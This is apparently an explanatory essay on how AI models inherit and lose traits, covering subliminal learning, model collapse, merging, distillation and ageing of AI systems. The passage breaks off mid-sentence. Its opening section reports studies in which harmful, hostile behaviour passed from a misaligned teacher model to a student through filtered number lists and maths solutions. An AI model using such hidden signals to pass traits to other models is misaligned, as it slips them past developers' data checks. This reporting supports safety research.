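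A model's output can also transmit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and gave a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

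Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The team fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The rate was about 8% for a student trained on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems, even though the team had discarded wrong answers and anything that looked suspicious.

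A student reliably picked up the preference only if it started from the same weights as its teacher or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that the two had the same starting point. This dependence on starting weights suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, because other models should have been able to learn from one too.

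The team also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Making the teacher prefer owls shifts its weights slightly, which changes the numbers it produces. When a student with the same starting weights takes a small training step towards those numbers, its weights move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, except in rare borderline cases. The student can therefore pick up the preference for owls by learning to imitate the numbers. A student with different starting weights needs different weight changes to imitate the same numbers.

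Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile, at least in open-weight models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to the GPT results. Rewording the data does not reliably prevent the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students often acquired the trait from paraphrased text too.

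### When collapse is a practical danger

Developers rarely train models in the way that produces the worst collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many well-known studies discard all earlier data after each generation, whereas developers keep it, add to it and improve its quality. They also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers could disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In the OPT-125m experiment, for instance, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

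Keeping old data can greatly reduce the build-up of errors across generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that errors grow when each generation's output replaces the previous data, but proves for a simple statistical model that they stay below a fixed limit when the output is added to the original data. Each new batch is then a smaller part of the whole, so its errors have less influence. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result under certain conditions, even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which accumulating data fails to prevent a rapid collapse.

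Models trained on large amounts of synthetic text have also kept improving. The K2-Horizon developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens alongside web text. Their largest model ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open-weight models released around the same time, most of them larger. The developers did not check most of the synthetic text for correctness. They argue that a wrong answer at the end of a long solution adds only a few bad tokens to thousands of useful ones, and that strict filtering would reduce diversity.

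They had to work hard to keep that diversity, because synthetic text at this scale "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns". They varied many features of each prompt independently, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. They also based some of the text on documents retrieved from the web. To check for repetition, they measured how much the generated text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more.

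Repetitive training data can harm a new model more than data with mistakes. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models that rewrote web pages as maths problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68%. Yet SmolLM2's text, which was less repetitive, made better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings.

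Mixing in real web text helped with every synthetic format Niklaus and colleagues tried. A student model trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, but one trained on half tutorials and half web text scored 14.3. The web text mainly restored common-sense reasoning. Mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the best web-only data, and those with 60% to 80% did best.

The type of synthetic text also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and saw no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, which keep much of the original content. Mixtures with about 30% rewritten pages worked well. However, mixtures containing newly generated textbooks showed patterns that collapse theory predicts.

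Researchers disagree about whether larger models can tolerate more synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that larger models were more robust, in tests of models with up to 12 billion weights and up to 50% synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well. Consistent with this, the K2-Horizon developers forecast that the mixture that worked best in their small test models would be the worst of three for a model about twenty times larger.

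Most of this evidence covers a single step from one model to the next, so it can't rule out a slow decline over many steps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each is trained on too little fresh real data. The danger is therefore greatest for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes models on their own output, with little outside data and without checking that the output stays varied. A company that keeps its archive of human text and adds to it faces much less risk of a general collapse.

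Rare knowledge is at risk when a new model learns from an older one. Schaeffer and colleagues take this risk seriously, although they consider the general threat from such training exaggerated. The models in *It's All Training* learned from text based mainly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and did much worse than similar models on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. If a language or a disease appears in one document in a million, a model could lose nearly everything about it with no visible change in its average score, and only a test of that subject would reveal the loss.

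## Does an AI system ever need a mate?

An AI system doesn't need a mate, since copying, fine-tuning and distillation can each start from a single parent. Developers sometimes combine several models anyway, hoping for a child with the strengths of all of them. One of the main theories of why sex persists in nature is that it also combines the strengths of different parents.

### Why sex persists

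Nearly all species exchange genes at least sometimes, despite the disadvantage of producing sons. *Sex as an Algorithm* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) describes the few that never do as recently evolved species that tend to die out without giving rise to new ones.

Sex is commonly explained by the variety it creates, but it also breaks up good combinations of genes, because each parent passes on only half of its own. *Not Just a Theory* reports that simple mathematical models exposed the weakness in this explanation by showing that sex need not increase variation and that extra variation need not make the offspring fitter.

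Muller and another geneticist, Ronald Fisher, independently proposed a more specific benefit. Suppose one useful variant arises in one individual and a different one in another. If the species is sexual, their descendants can mate and have young that carry both. If it is clonal, the two lines compete until one dies out, and the surviving line can then gain the missing variant only through a new mutation. According to *The maintenance of sex*, this Fisher-Muller effect needs large populations and high mutation rates, because otherwise two useful variants rarely spread at the same time.

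*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) tested the idea on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Half of the 32 populations carried a small ring of DNA that lets cells pass genes to one another, and the other half carried a disabled version. After 1,000 generations at a high mutation rate, fitness had risen by about 43% with gene exchange and 32% without it. At a low mutation rate the gains were 32% and 29%, so exchange helped more where more mutations competed.

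Cooper also followed useful mutations in a single gene. They took an average of 300 generations to spread through a whole population with gene exchange, and 900 generations without it. In one population without exchange, carriers of one such mutation went from a 3.4% advantage over their rivals to a 2.6% disadvantage, because the rivals had acquired useful mutations of their own.

Livnat and Papadimitriou argue instead that sex favours genes that mix well. Suppose a gene has two variants, and each can occur with any of three equally common partner genes. The first variant gives a fitness of 1.10 with one partner and 0.90 with the other two, an average of 0.97. The second gives 1.02 with all three. In a clonal population, the 1.10 combination takes over. Sex keeps breaking up that combination, so the second variant spreads because its average fitness is higher. Sex therefore works as a randomised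 test of each variant in many combinations.

This kind of selection produces a good population rather than outstanding individuals. Livnat and Papadimitriou suggest this is why genetic algorithms, optimisation programs that imitate sexual reproduction, have generally been less successful than simpler search methods. A model developer usually wants one outstanding model and can copy it without breaking up whatever makes it good.

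*The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* credits the mixing theory with helping to motivate dropout, an advance that contributed to the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012. In dropout, the training program switches off randomly chosen units of a network, so that each unit has to be useful alongside many different combinations of other units.

### Three ways to combine models

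Suppose a developer fine-tunes copies of one model for maths, coding and law. During training, a weight that was 1.00 in the original rises by 0.30 in the maths copy, falls by 0.12 in the coding copy and rises by 0.03 in the law copy.

**Averaging** takes the mean of the three changes, which is 0.07, so the merged model's weight is 1.07. The developer repeats this for every weight and can give some specialists more influence than others. The calculation takes little computing power and needs no training data.

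**Dropping conflicting changes** is meant to stop the specialists' changes from cancelling one another out. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a popular version called TIES. It first removes the smallest changes, here the law specialist's 0.03. It then adds up the rest to decide on a direction. The total is +0.18, so it discards the coding specialist's negative change and averages what remains. The new weight is 1.30, which keeps the maths specialist's change at full strength but loses the coding specialist's.

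**Routing** keeps all three specialists intact. A small additional program, the router, sends each question to the specialist trained for it.

Averaging dilutes rare changes, a weakness that Gilestro traces to an old argument about heredity. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if children were an average of their parents, a rare useful trait would be halved at every mating and soon disappear. Genes avoid this because a child inherits a variant whole or not at all. But when models are averaged, if a weight has changed in only one of ten specialists, the merged model keeps a tenth of the change.

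Routing avoids the dilution but needs memory for every specialist. A merged model is no larger than one of its parents, and *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) points out that it runs just as fast. Since memory limits how many instances an operator can run, the merged model's smaller size is a considerable advantage.

### Can the child beat its parents?

Gilestro trained specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, each with a small add-on to the weights of a shared base model. With a base of 0.5 billion weights, a model merged from the specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. Each merged model combined useful changes from separate lines, as in the Fisher-Muller effect.

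The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. At 7 billion weights, the averaged model and the best specialist both scored 41%, while routing reached 50%. With a different base model of 1.7 billion weights, averaging scored 17%, below the best specialist, and routing scored 33%.

Gilestro's explanation is that the large base model could already do most of the easy tasks, so diluting the specialists' training did little harm. On hard tasks, most of the ability came from the specialised training, and averaging weakened that ability. This suggests that averaging works worst for abilities the original model lacks, which are the ones a developer most needs to add.

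### Why parents usually need a common ancestor

Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. If unit 1 responds to curves and unit 2 to straight lines in one network, the reverse may be true in the other. Averaging the two networks would then mix curves with lines in both units. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a network with *L* layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)<sup>*L*</sup>.

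Models fine-tuned from the same parent inherit its order, so their units still match. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call shared starting weights the single most important condition for merging. They also give a limit on the damage from averaging two models with weights *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub>:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (*K*/8) × ‖*θ*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>2</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>.

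Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, *K* measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change, and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit. Models that have moved only a little from a common parent are therefore safe to average, but the formula doesn't show that averaging distant models must fail.

Gilestro tested what makes averaging two networks fail. Averaging two small image classifiers trained separately on the same task raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points. Reordering the units to match before averaging removed almost all of that increase. But when Gilestro trained two networks to give conflicting labels to the same images, averaging raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points, and reordering hardly reduced it.

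Long separation did no harm by itself in these tests. Gilestro took two copies of a network and trained each on image classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each copy forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% on the full set, but the network made by averaging the two copies scored 95.5%.

Language models showed the same pattern. Gilestro taught two specialist parent models opposite conventions for requests that don't state a direction, such as "sort this list". Each parent scored between 23% and 25% on these questions, but the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs. A single model can't give both answers to the same question, so it has to break at least one parent's convention. Similarly, in biology, two lineages can have genes that work well separately but not together in a hybrid.

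A developer can check compatibility before merging by asking both parent models the same questions and counting how often they disagree. Across 39 pairs, this count had a correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging. The distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable relation to the damage.

Other evidence suggests that distance does matter once the training is extensive. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of specialists derived from a model with 7 billion weights. The merged model scored 36.9 overall, against 31.3 for the original. When the specialists had also been trained further on large collections of text in their subjects, the merged model scored only 6.5. Gilestro's language specialists had only small add-ons trained on narrow tasks, so they had probably diverged much less.

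Incompatible weights don't prevent distillation, so the closest thing to a species barrier between AI systems affects merging but not all inheritance.

### Choosing a partner

Finding a good merge by hand takes a lot of trial and error. The Japanese company Sakana AI automated the search with M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches). *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes an archive of models that are repeatedly merged to produce children. A child replaces the worst model in the archive if it performs better.

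The program makes each child from two parents, *A* and *B*. It picks a random split point in their lists of weights and a random mixing ratio *w*:

child = [mix<sub>*w*</sub>(*A*<sub>before</sub>, *B*<sub>before</sub>), mix<sub>1−*w*</sub>(*A*<sub>after</sub>, *B*<sub>after</sub>)].

If the child's weights are 70% *A* and 30% *B* before the split point, the proportions reverse after it. Earlier methods fixed the boundaries in advance, often between the network's layers. In M2N2 the split can fall anywhere, and successive generations add further splits, much as chromosomes exchange segments at different places.

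Models compete for limited credit. Let *s<sub>j</sub>*(*A*) be model *A*'s score on test question *j*, *c<sub>j</sub>* the total credit available for that question, and *z<sub>j</sub>* the sum of all the archive's scores on it. Then

fitness(*A*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*(*A*) / (*z<sub>j</sub>* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ten models answer a question correctly, each receives a tenth of a point. A model that alone answers a question gets the whole point. A specialist with an unusual skill can therefore stay in the archive even if its average score is low.

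The program picks the first parent by fitness and the second by how well it makes up for the first parent's weaknesses:

attraction(*A*, *B*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*c<sub>j</sub>* / (*z<sub>j</sub>* + *ε*)] × max(*s<sub>j</sub>*(*B*) − *s<sub>j</sub>*(*A*), 0).

Only questions on which *B* beats *A* count towards *B*'s attraction, and those that few models can answer count most. Suppose *A* fails four questions. One possible partner solves three of them, but ten models in the archive can solve each of those, so its attraction is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Another solves only the fourth question, which no other model can solve, so its attraction is 1. The program is more likely to pick the second partner.

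Abrantes and colleagues used M2N2 to combine a model specialised in maths with an agent trained for tasks such as online shopping. Both came from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Model | School maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Earlier search method, one mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
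| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The child had the best average but lost almost half of its parent's maths score. Sending each question to the right parent would have averaged 81.6, but would have required keeping both models in memory. It is also unclear whether choosing partners helped in this experiment. Without the attraction score the average was 63.0, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. Without the movable split point it fell further, to 61.2.

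M2N2 did better with image generators. It merged three models that worked mainly from English prompts with one trained on Japanese, and used only Japanese captions to choose which merged models to keep. The resulting model produced images closer to real photographs than any parent did, and it still worked with English prompts.

Diversity mattered most when the program evolved a small digit classifier from random weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster at first when it combined parents, but its models soon became alike and it settled on a worse solution. M2N2 prevented this by making its models compete for credit.

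### What happens over several generations?

One successful merge doesn't show that a population should keep merging. Gilestro's six-generation experiment, in which the three lines learned the same skills in different orders, also compared several rules for when to merge.

| Rule | Accuracy across all six skills at the end |
|---|---|
| Merge with another line in every generation | 27% |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
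| Merge only if the child beats its unmerged parent | 79.2% |
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Teach one model all six skills | 80% |

Merging helped at the start, when each line had skills the others lacked. At that stage, lines that could refuse a merge led lines that never merged by 68% to 60%. By the last generation, the lines that could refuse a merge refused every one. Lines that had to merge kept up for three generations and then collapsed.

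Conflicting conventions were part of the problem. One skill required the answer "yes" or "no", while another used "1" or "2" for a similar choice. But the collapse came at about the same time even when Gilestro saved these two skills for the last two generations, so the conflict cannot explain its timing. By then, the lines' add-ons were older and held more skills, and the experiment couldn't separate these two causes. An ancestor was a safer partner than another line because it shared all the conventions its descendant had learned up to the ancestor's generation.

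The 80% for a single model shows why AI development can do without sex. Useful mutations in two different animals can combine only if the animals' descendants mate. A developer with training data for two skills can put both sets into one training run. The skills then don't have to arise in separate lines, which removes the problem that the Fisher-Muller effect solves.

However, merging had little chance to raise the final score in this experiment, because every line eventually received the data for every skill. A partner could only provide a skill earlier than the line would have acquired it anyway. Merging is more useful when the data for some skill are private or lost and only the trained model is available.

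### When training one model on everything is not the best choice

Retraining on everything takes more training each time a developer adds a subject. Adding four subjects one at a time, and retraining on every subject so far at each step, takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of subject training. Training a separate specialist for each subject takes four. With 20 subjects, retraining takes 210 rounds and training specialists takes 20.

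Morrison and colleagues tested the modular approach with specialists in maths, coding, tool use and safety. They put the four specialists and the original model into one network and trained a router to choose between them. The network scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 scored by a model retrained on all the data through every stage. The retrained model was much better at coding, scoring 59.6 against the network's 49.9. But with the network, a developer can replace the coding specialist without retraining the others.

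Different kinds of training can also interfere with each other. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes developers who wanted one model for a company's internal use that could follow strict instructions, call software tools and handle general requests. When they trained for several goals at once, the model became worse at following instructions. They instead trained three specialist models and merged them, testing many mixing ratios to find the best.

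### How leading developers combine models now

*Command A* (2025), a report from Cohere, describes how the company built a major commercial model by averaging separately trained specialists, with mixing ratios chosen largely by hand. More complicated merging methods brought no significant improvement. Giving one specialist more weight usually improved the merged model in that specialist's subject, but the effect on other subjects was hard to predict.

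During 2026, several leading developers of open-weight models turned to distillation from several teachers. They train specialists from one checkpoint, then train a single student to match each specialist in that specialist's subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this method for specialists in areas such as maths, coding and following instructions. For the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek had combined the specialists by fine-tuning on their answers, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that Nvidia also adopted distillation from several teachers.

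In this newer kind of distillation, the student writes its own answer and the specialist supplies its probabilities for each next token. If *p* is the student's probability for a possible token and *q* is the specialist's, the penalty is

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

summed over the possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2 while the specialist gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.83. Because the student learns from its own answers, it gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which it would rarely see in a specialist's finished answers.

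*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained as a student of five specialist models. Its developers chose this method because averaging models often caused a "see-saw effect", in which an improvement in one subject made another worse. Unlike an animal with two parents, a student model can have as many teachers as its developer can train.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Their six specialists had trained extensively and separately, and had moved far from the model they started from. The researchers measured how much of the specialists' average improvement the combined model kept.

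| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24% |
| Dropping conflicting changes (TIES) | 42% |
| Basic distillation from several teachers | 30% |
| Best earlier distillation recipe | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97% |

Basic distillation did worse than the best merge, so the change of method alone doesn't explain the success. The full recipe also involved choosing questions that a specialist could answer and the student couldn't, and giving each specialist equal influence. The differences in scores were small. The specialists averaged 73.7 in their own subjects, compared with 70.1 for the starting model, so 97% of the improvement is about 3.5 points.

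The best recipe still used merging. Liang and colleagues averaged the starting model and all six specialists, then trained the result as the student. For general reasoning, starting from this average raised the overlap between the student's and the specialist's 32 most likely next tokens from 69% to 75%, which made the specialist's corrections easier to use.

The student in these methods usually shares an ancestor with its teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers Nvidia's models of October 2026, the student for the Super model is the checkpoint from which the specialists branched. In the first stage of distillation, four specialists guide 90% of the training, and a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint guides the other 10% to limit unwanted changes.

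Averaging also helps within a single training run, where the parents are successive checkpoints of the same model. *WSM* (2025) treats this as a separate use of merging because it isn't meant to combine different skills. Each training step shifts the weights partly at random, and averaging several checkpoints cancels some of that noise. Developers normally get a similar benefit by making the steps smaller towards the end of training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging could match this without the extra training, so developers can judge a model's progress with less compute. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia chose such an average as the final base model after training on 25 trillion tokens.

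People without a large computer or the original training data benefit most from merging existing specialists. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (*Mergenetic*, 2025) reported that about 30% of the models on a well-known public ranking of open-weight models were merges. Their software searches for good merges on a single consumer graphics card. They used it to combine a model specialised in English maths with one fine-tuned for Japanese, and the child's accuracy on Japanese maths problems was 10% to 20% higher than either parent's.

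## Do AI systems age?

A file of weights does not age. Its owner can copy it without error, and with the same software a copy will work in ten years exactly as the original does today. But a working AI system also needs chips, software, reasonably recent knowledge and, if its developer wants to keep training it, the ability to learn. All of these can get worse with time, though the developer can usually reverse the decline.

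### Why animals age, and whether the reasons apply to software

Most biologists think animals age because natural selection is weak late in life, even though an animal that stayed healthy for longer could leave more young. If accidents and predators kill 10% of a species every year, regardless of age, only 12% of those born are still alive at 20. A mutation that kills its carriers at 20 has no effect on the 88% that have already died, and they may have passed it on before then. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* adds that selection also weakens with age in a growing population because young born late make up a smaller share of the total than young born early.

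The biologist Peter Medawar concluded that harmful mutations with late effects build up over generations because selection hardly removes them. *Ethical and social implications of approaching death prediction in humans* dates this theory, mutation accumulation, to 1952. Software can contain late-acting faults for a similar reason. Testers usually run a program for a short time, so they may miss a fault that appears only after years. For example, many older programs count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a 32-bit number that will overflow in January 2038. Unlike natural selection, programmers can predict when this will happen and fix the fault beforehand.

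In 1957 George Williams argued that selection can favour a gene that helps early in life and does harm later, an effect called antagonistic pleiotropy. Dujon, Asselin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, cite a variant of the APOE gene. It raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease, but women who carry it have fertility advantages. Dujon and colleagues consider the evidence for such genes compelling, although *Pleiotropic Effects of mTOR and Autophagy During Development and Aging* notes that tests of the theory have sometimes given contradictory results.

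This theory has a close counterpart in the training of neural networks. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) cites a finding that stronger weight decay can leave a model better able to learn new things later, even though it predicts text less well at the end of its main training. A developer who chooses the weight decay strength that gives the best model at release may therefore be giving up some of its later ability to learn.

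Thomas Kirkwood's 1977 disposable soma theory ("soma" means the body) holds, according to *Exploring juventology*, that organisms have limited energy and must divide it between reproduction and maintenance, so the body gradually deteriorates. This conflict hardly exists for an AI model stored as a file, because checking and recopying the file takes almost no resources compared with training a new model. Running models does involve a similar trade-off, because chips that serve an old model can't serve a new one at the same time, so AI companies have to divide their chips between them.

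Even in biology, these pressures don't make ageing inevitable, as hydra shows. Flatt and Partridge (2018) point out in *Horizons in the evolution of aging* that trade-offs involving lifespan can sometimes be broken.

### Why stored weights need not decay

Storage devices wear out. Flash memory slowly leaks electric charge, and hard drives fail. The information survives because digital storage only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1. Suppose a device reads any charge above 0.5 as a 1. If a stored 1 fades from 1.0 to 0.8, the device still reads it correctly, and copying it writes a fresh 1.0. An analogue copy would keep the 0.8, and the next copy would add another error.

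If the charge fades below 0.5, the device misreads the bit, but error correction can repair the mistake. The simplest method stores every bit three times and takes the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. In a one-terabyte file of weights, that reduces the expected number of wrong bits from 8 million to about 24. Practical codes need much less extra space. Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits and can correct any single wrong bit among the 72.

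Backups protect against the loss of a whole device. Suppose a company keeps copies at three sites, each with a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, each 1,000-gigabyte copy costs $240 a year.

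The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that copies are lost independently. A bankruptcy, a deliberate deletion or a lost encryption key could make every copy inaccessible at once. Whether weights survive for decades therefore depends much more on the organisation that holds them than on the disks.

### Knowledge that dies with its machine

Exact copying requires digital chips to behave identically despite small physical differences between them, which takes precise manufacture and a lot of power. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes an alternative called mortal computation, in which a computer learns to use the peculiarities of its own hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes a 2022 paper in which Hinton wrote that this kind of computation "dies with the hardware".

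An analogue chip can multiply by applying a voltage to a component. The resulting current equals the voltage times the component's conductance, so the conductance can serve as a weight, and joining several wires adds their currents. A digital chip needs many switching transistors for the same calculation. But no two analogue components are exactly alike, so a weight set to 0.50 might act as 0.47 on one chip and 0.54 on another. A network that learns on the first chip adapts its other weights to the 0.47, so copying all its settings to the second chip gives different results.

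Knowledge can still pass to a newer machine through distillation, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital models don't need distillation to move between machines, because the same weights work on any suitable machine. They can also use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. Hinton says it scales far better than any known learning method for analogue hardware.

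The attraction of mortal computation is its low power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the New Carlisle data centre has about 1,600 watts for each H100-equivalent (though one such chip can serve many sessions). *Mortal Computation* (2023) stresses this advantage because of climate change, and argues that artificial general intelligence may need mortal computation. The leading language models have so far all run on digital hardware, so the case for saving energy looks stronger than the case that general intelligence needs mortal computation.

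On the forum LessWrong, a user called nicky objected that the ability to duplicate a trained model would be worth more than the energy saved, unless analogue machines were several orders of magnitude cheaper. For example, if a training run costs $500 million and a million instances use the result, training costs $500 per instance, whereas a million mortal machines would each have to be trained separately.

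Another LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023), doubts in *Hinton* that the knowledge would be trapped. Someone could scan the chip, convert the scan into settings for a new one, and use distillation to correct the remaining errors. The same user suggests that the savings don't depend on mortality. Present chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, and a chip that calculated inside its memory would avoid this while still running copyable software.

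Whether scanning could work depends partly on what mortal computation is. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's paper. On the first, mortal computation is ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't know, so good enough measurements would make it copyable, though an engineer might be unable to make them. On the second, it relies on physical properties that go beyond ordinary computation, so no list of settings would capture it and better instruments would not help.

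### Chips fail, but the model survives

Large training runs use so many chips that some fail every day. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, so a single chip is fairly reliable. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour.

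Meta nevertheless spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because the system could restart from a recent checkpoint. The average interruption therefore delayed training by less than 20 minutes. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes hardware interruptions several times an hour. Google's system could continue on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed, so each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

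A chip that produces wrong results without stopping is harder to deal with, because the errors can end up in the model's weights. Google's system repeated any training step that looked suspicious and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware error, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. Engineers could then remove the faulty chip and keep the correct result.

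An AI system can recover almost fully from hardware failure. The operator has to buy new chips and loses some time, but the model keeps its knowledge. A session can also continue on another chip if the software has saved the session's text.

### Knowledge and software go out of date

A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, and the weights contain nothing about later events. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a subject can stop well before the official cutoff, partly because newly collected web text contains many old versions of pages.

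Unlike memory loss, stale knowledge involves no change to the weights. The cheapest remedy is to put recent text into the context, for example through a web search, but the operator has to repeat this in every session that needs it. Fine-tuning on recent text lasts longer but costs more and risks catastrophic forgetting. Training a successor is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive.

Software changes can make a perfectly preserved model unusable. To run the weights, an operator needs the code that describes the network, the program that splits text into tokens, and drivers that suit the chips. If any of these is missing, nobody can use the weights. Engineers can avoid the problem by storing the software with the weights. Otherwise, they can write new software or make a new computer imitate the old one, if someone kept a good enough description.

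Programs that depend on a model go out of date too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings that the company removed from the October 2026 version of its interface, all of which controlled how varied a model's output was. A program that still sends these settings to that version gets an error. Somebody has to maintain the program, though the repair may take only one line of code.

### Long sessions get worse

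An instance can become less reliable as its context fills up. *Context Rot* (2025), by the software company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same instructions either all at once or bit by bit over a conversation. Average scores were 39% lower in the conversations. The models often guessed at missing details early on and then kept relying on those guesses.

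When the team put all the pieces into a single message, scores returned almost to normal. The conversation had lowered the scores, and starting a new session reversed the drop. These tests used models that are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

Of the problems that AI systems develop over time, a full context is the easiest to reverse. The operator can start another instance from the same weights and give it a summary of the work so far. Agent software often does this automatically when the context is nearly full. The new instance lacks whatever the summary leaves out, such as the reason for rejecting an earlier plan. A tired person recovers by sleeping, which takes hours but doesn't require choosing in advance what to remember.

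### Networks can lose the ability to learn

Long training can make a neural network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues brought wide attention to it with *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks, one after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. They prevented the decline by regularly giving the least useful units new random weights.

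Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues later looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They then discarded the copy, so the original never learned any Vietnamese.

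At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights began to decline after the seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt switches between languages can't be the only cause.

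The team fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

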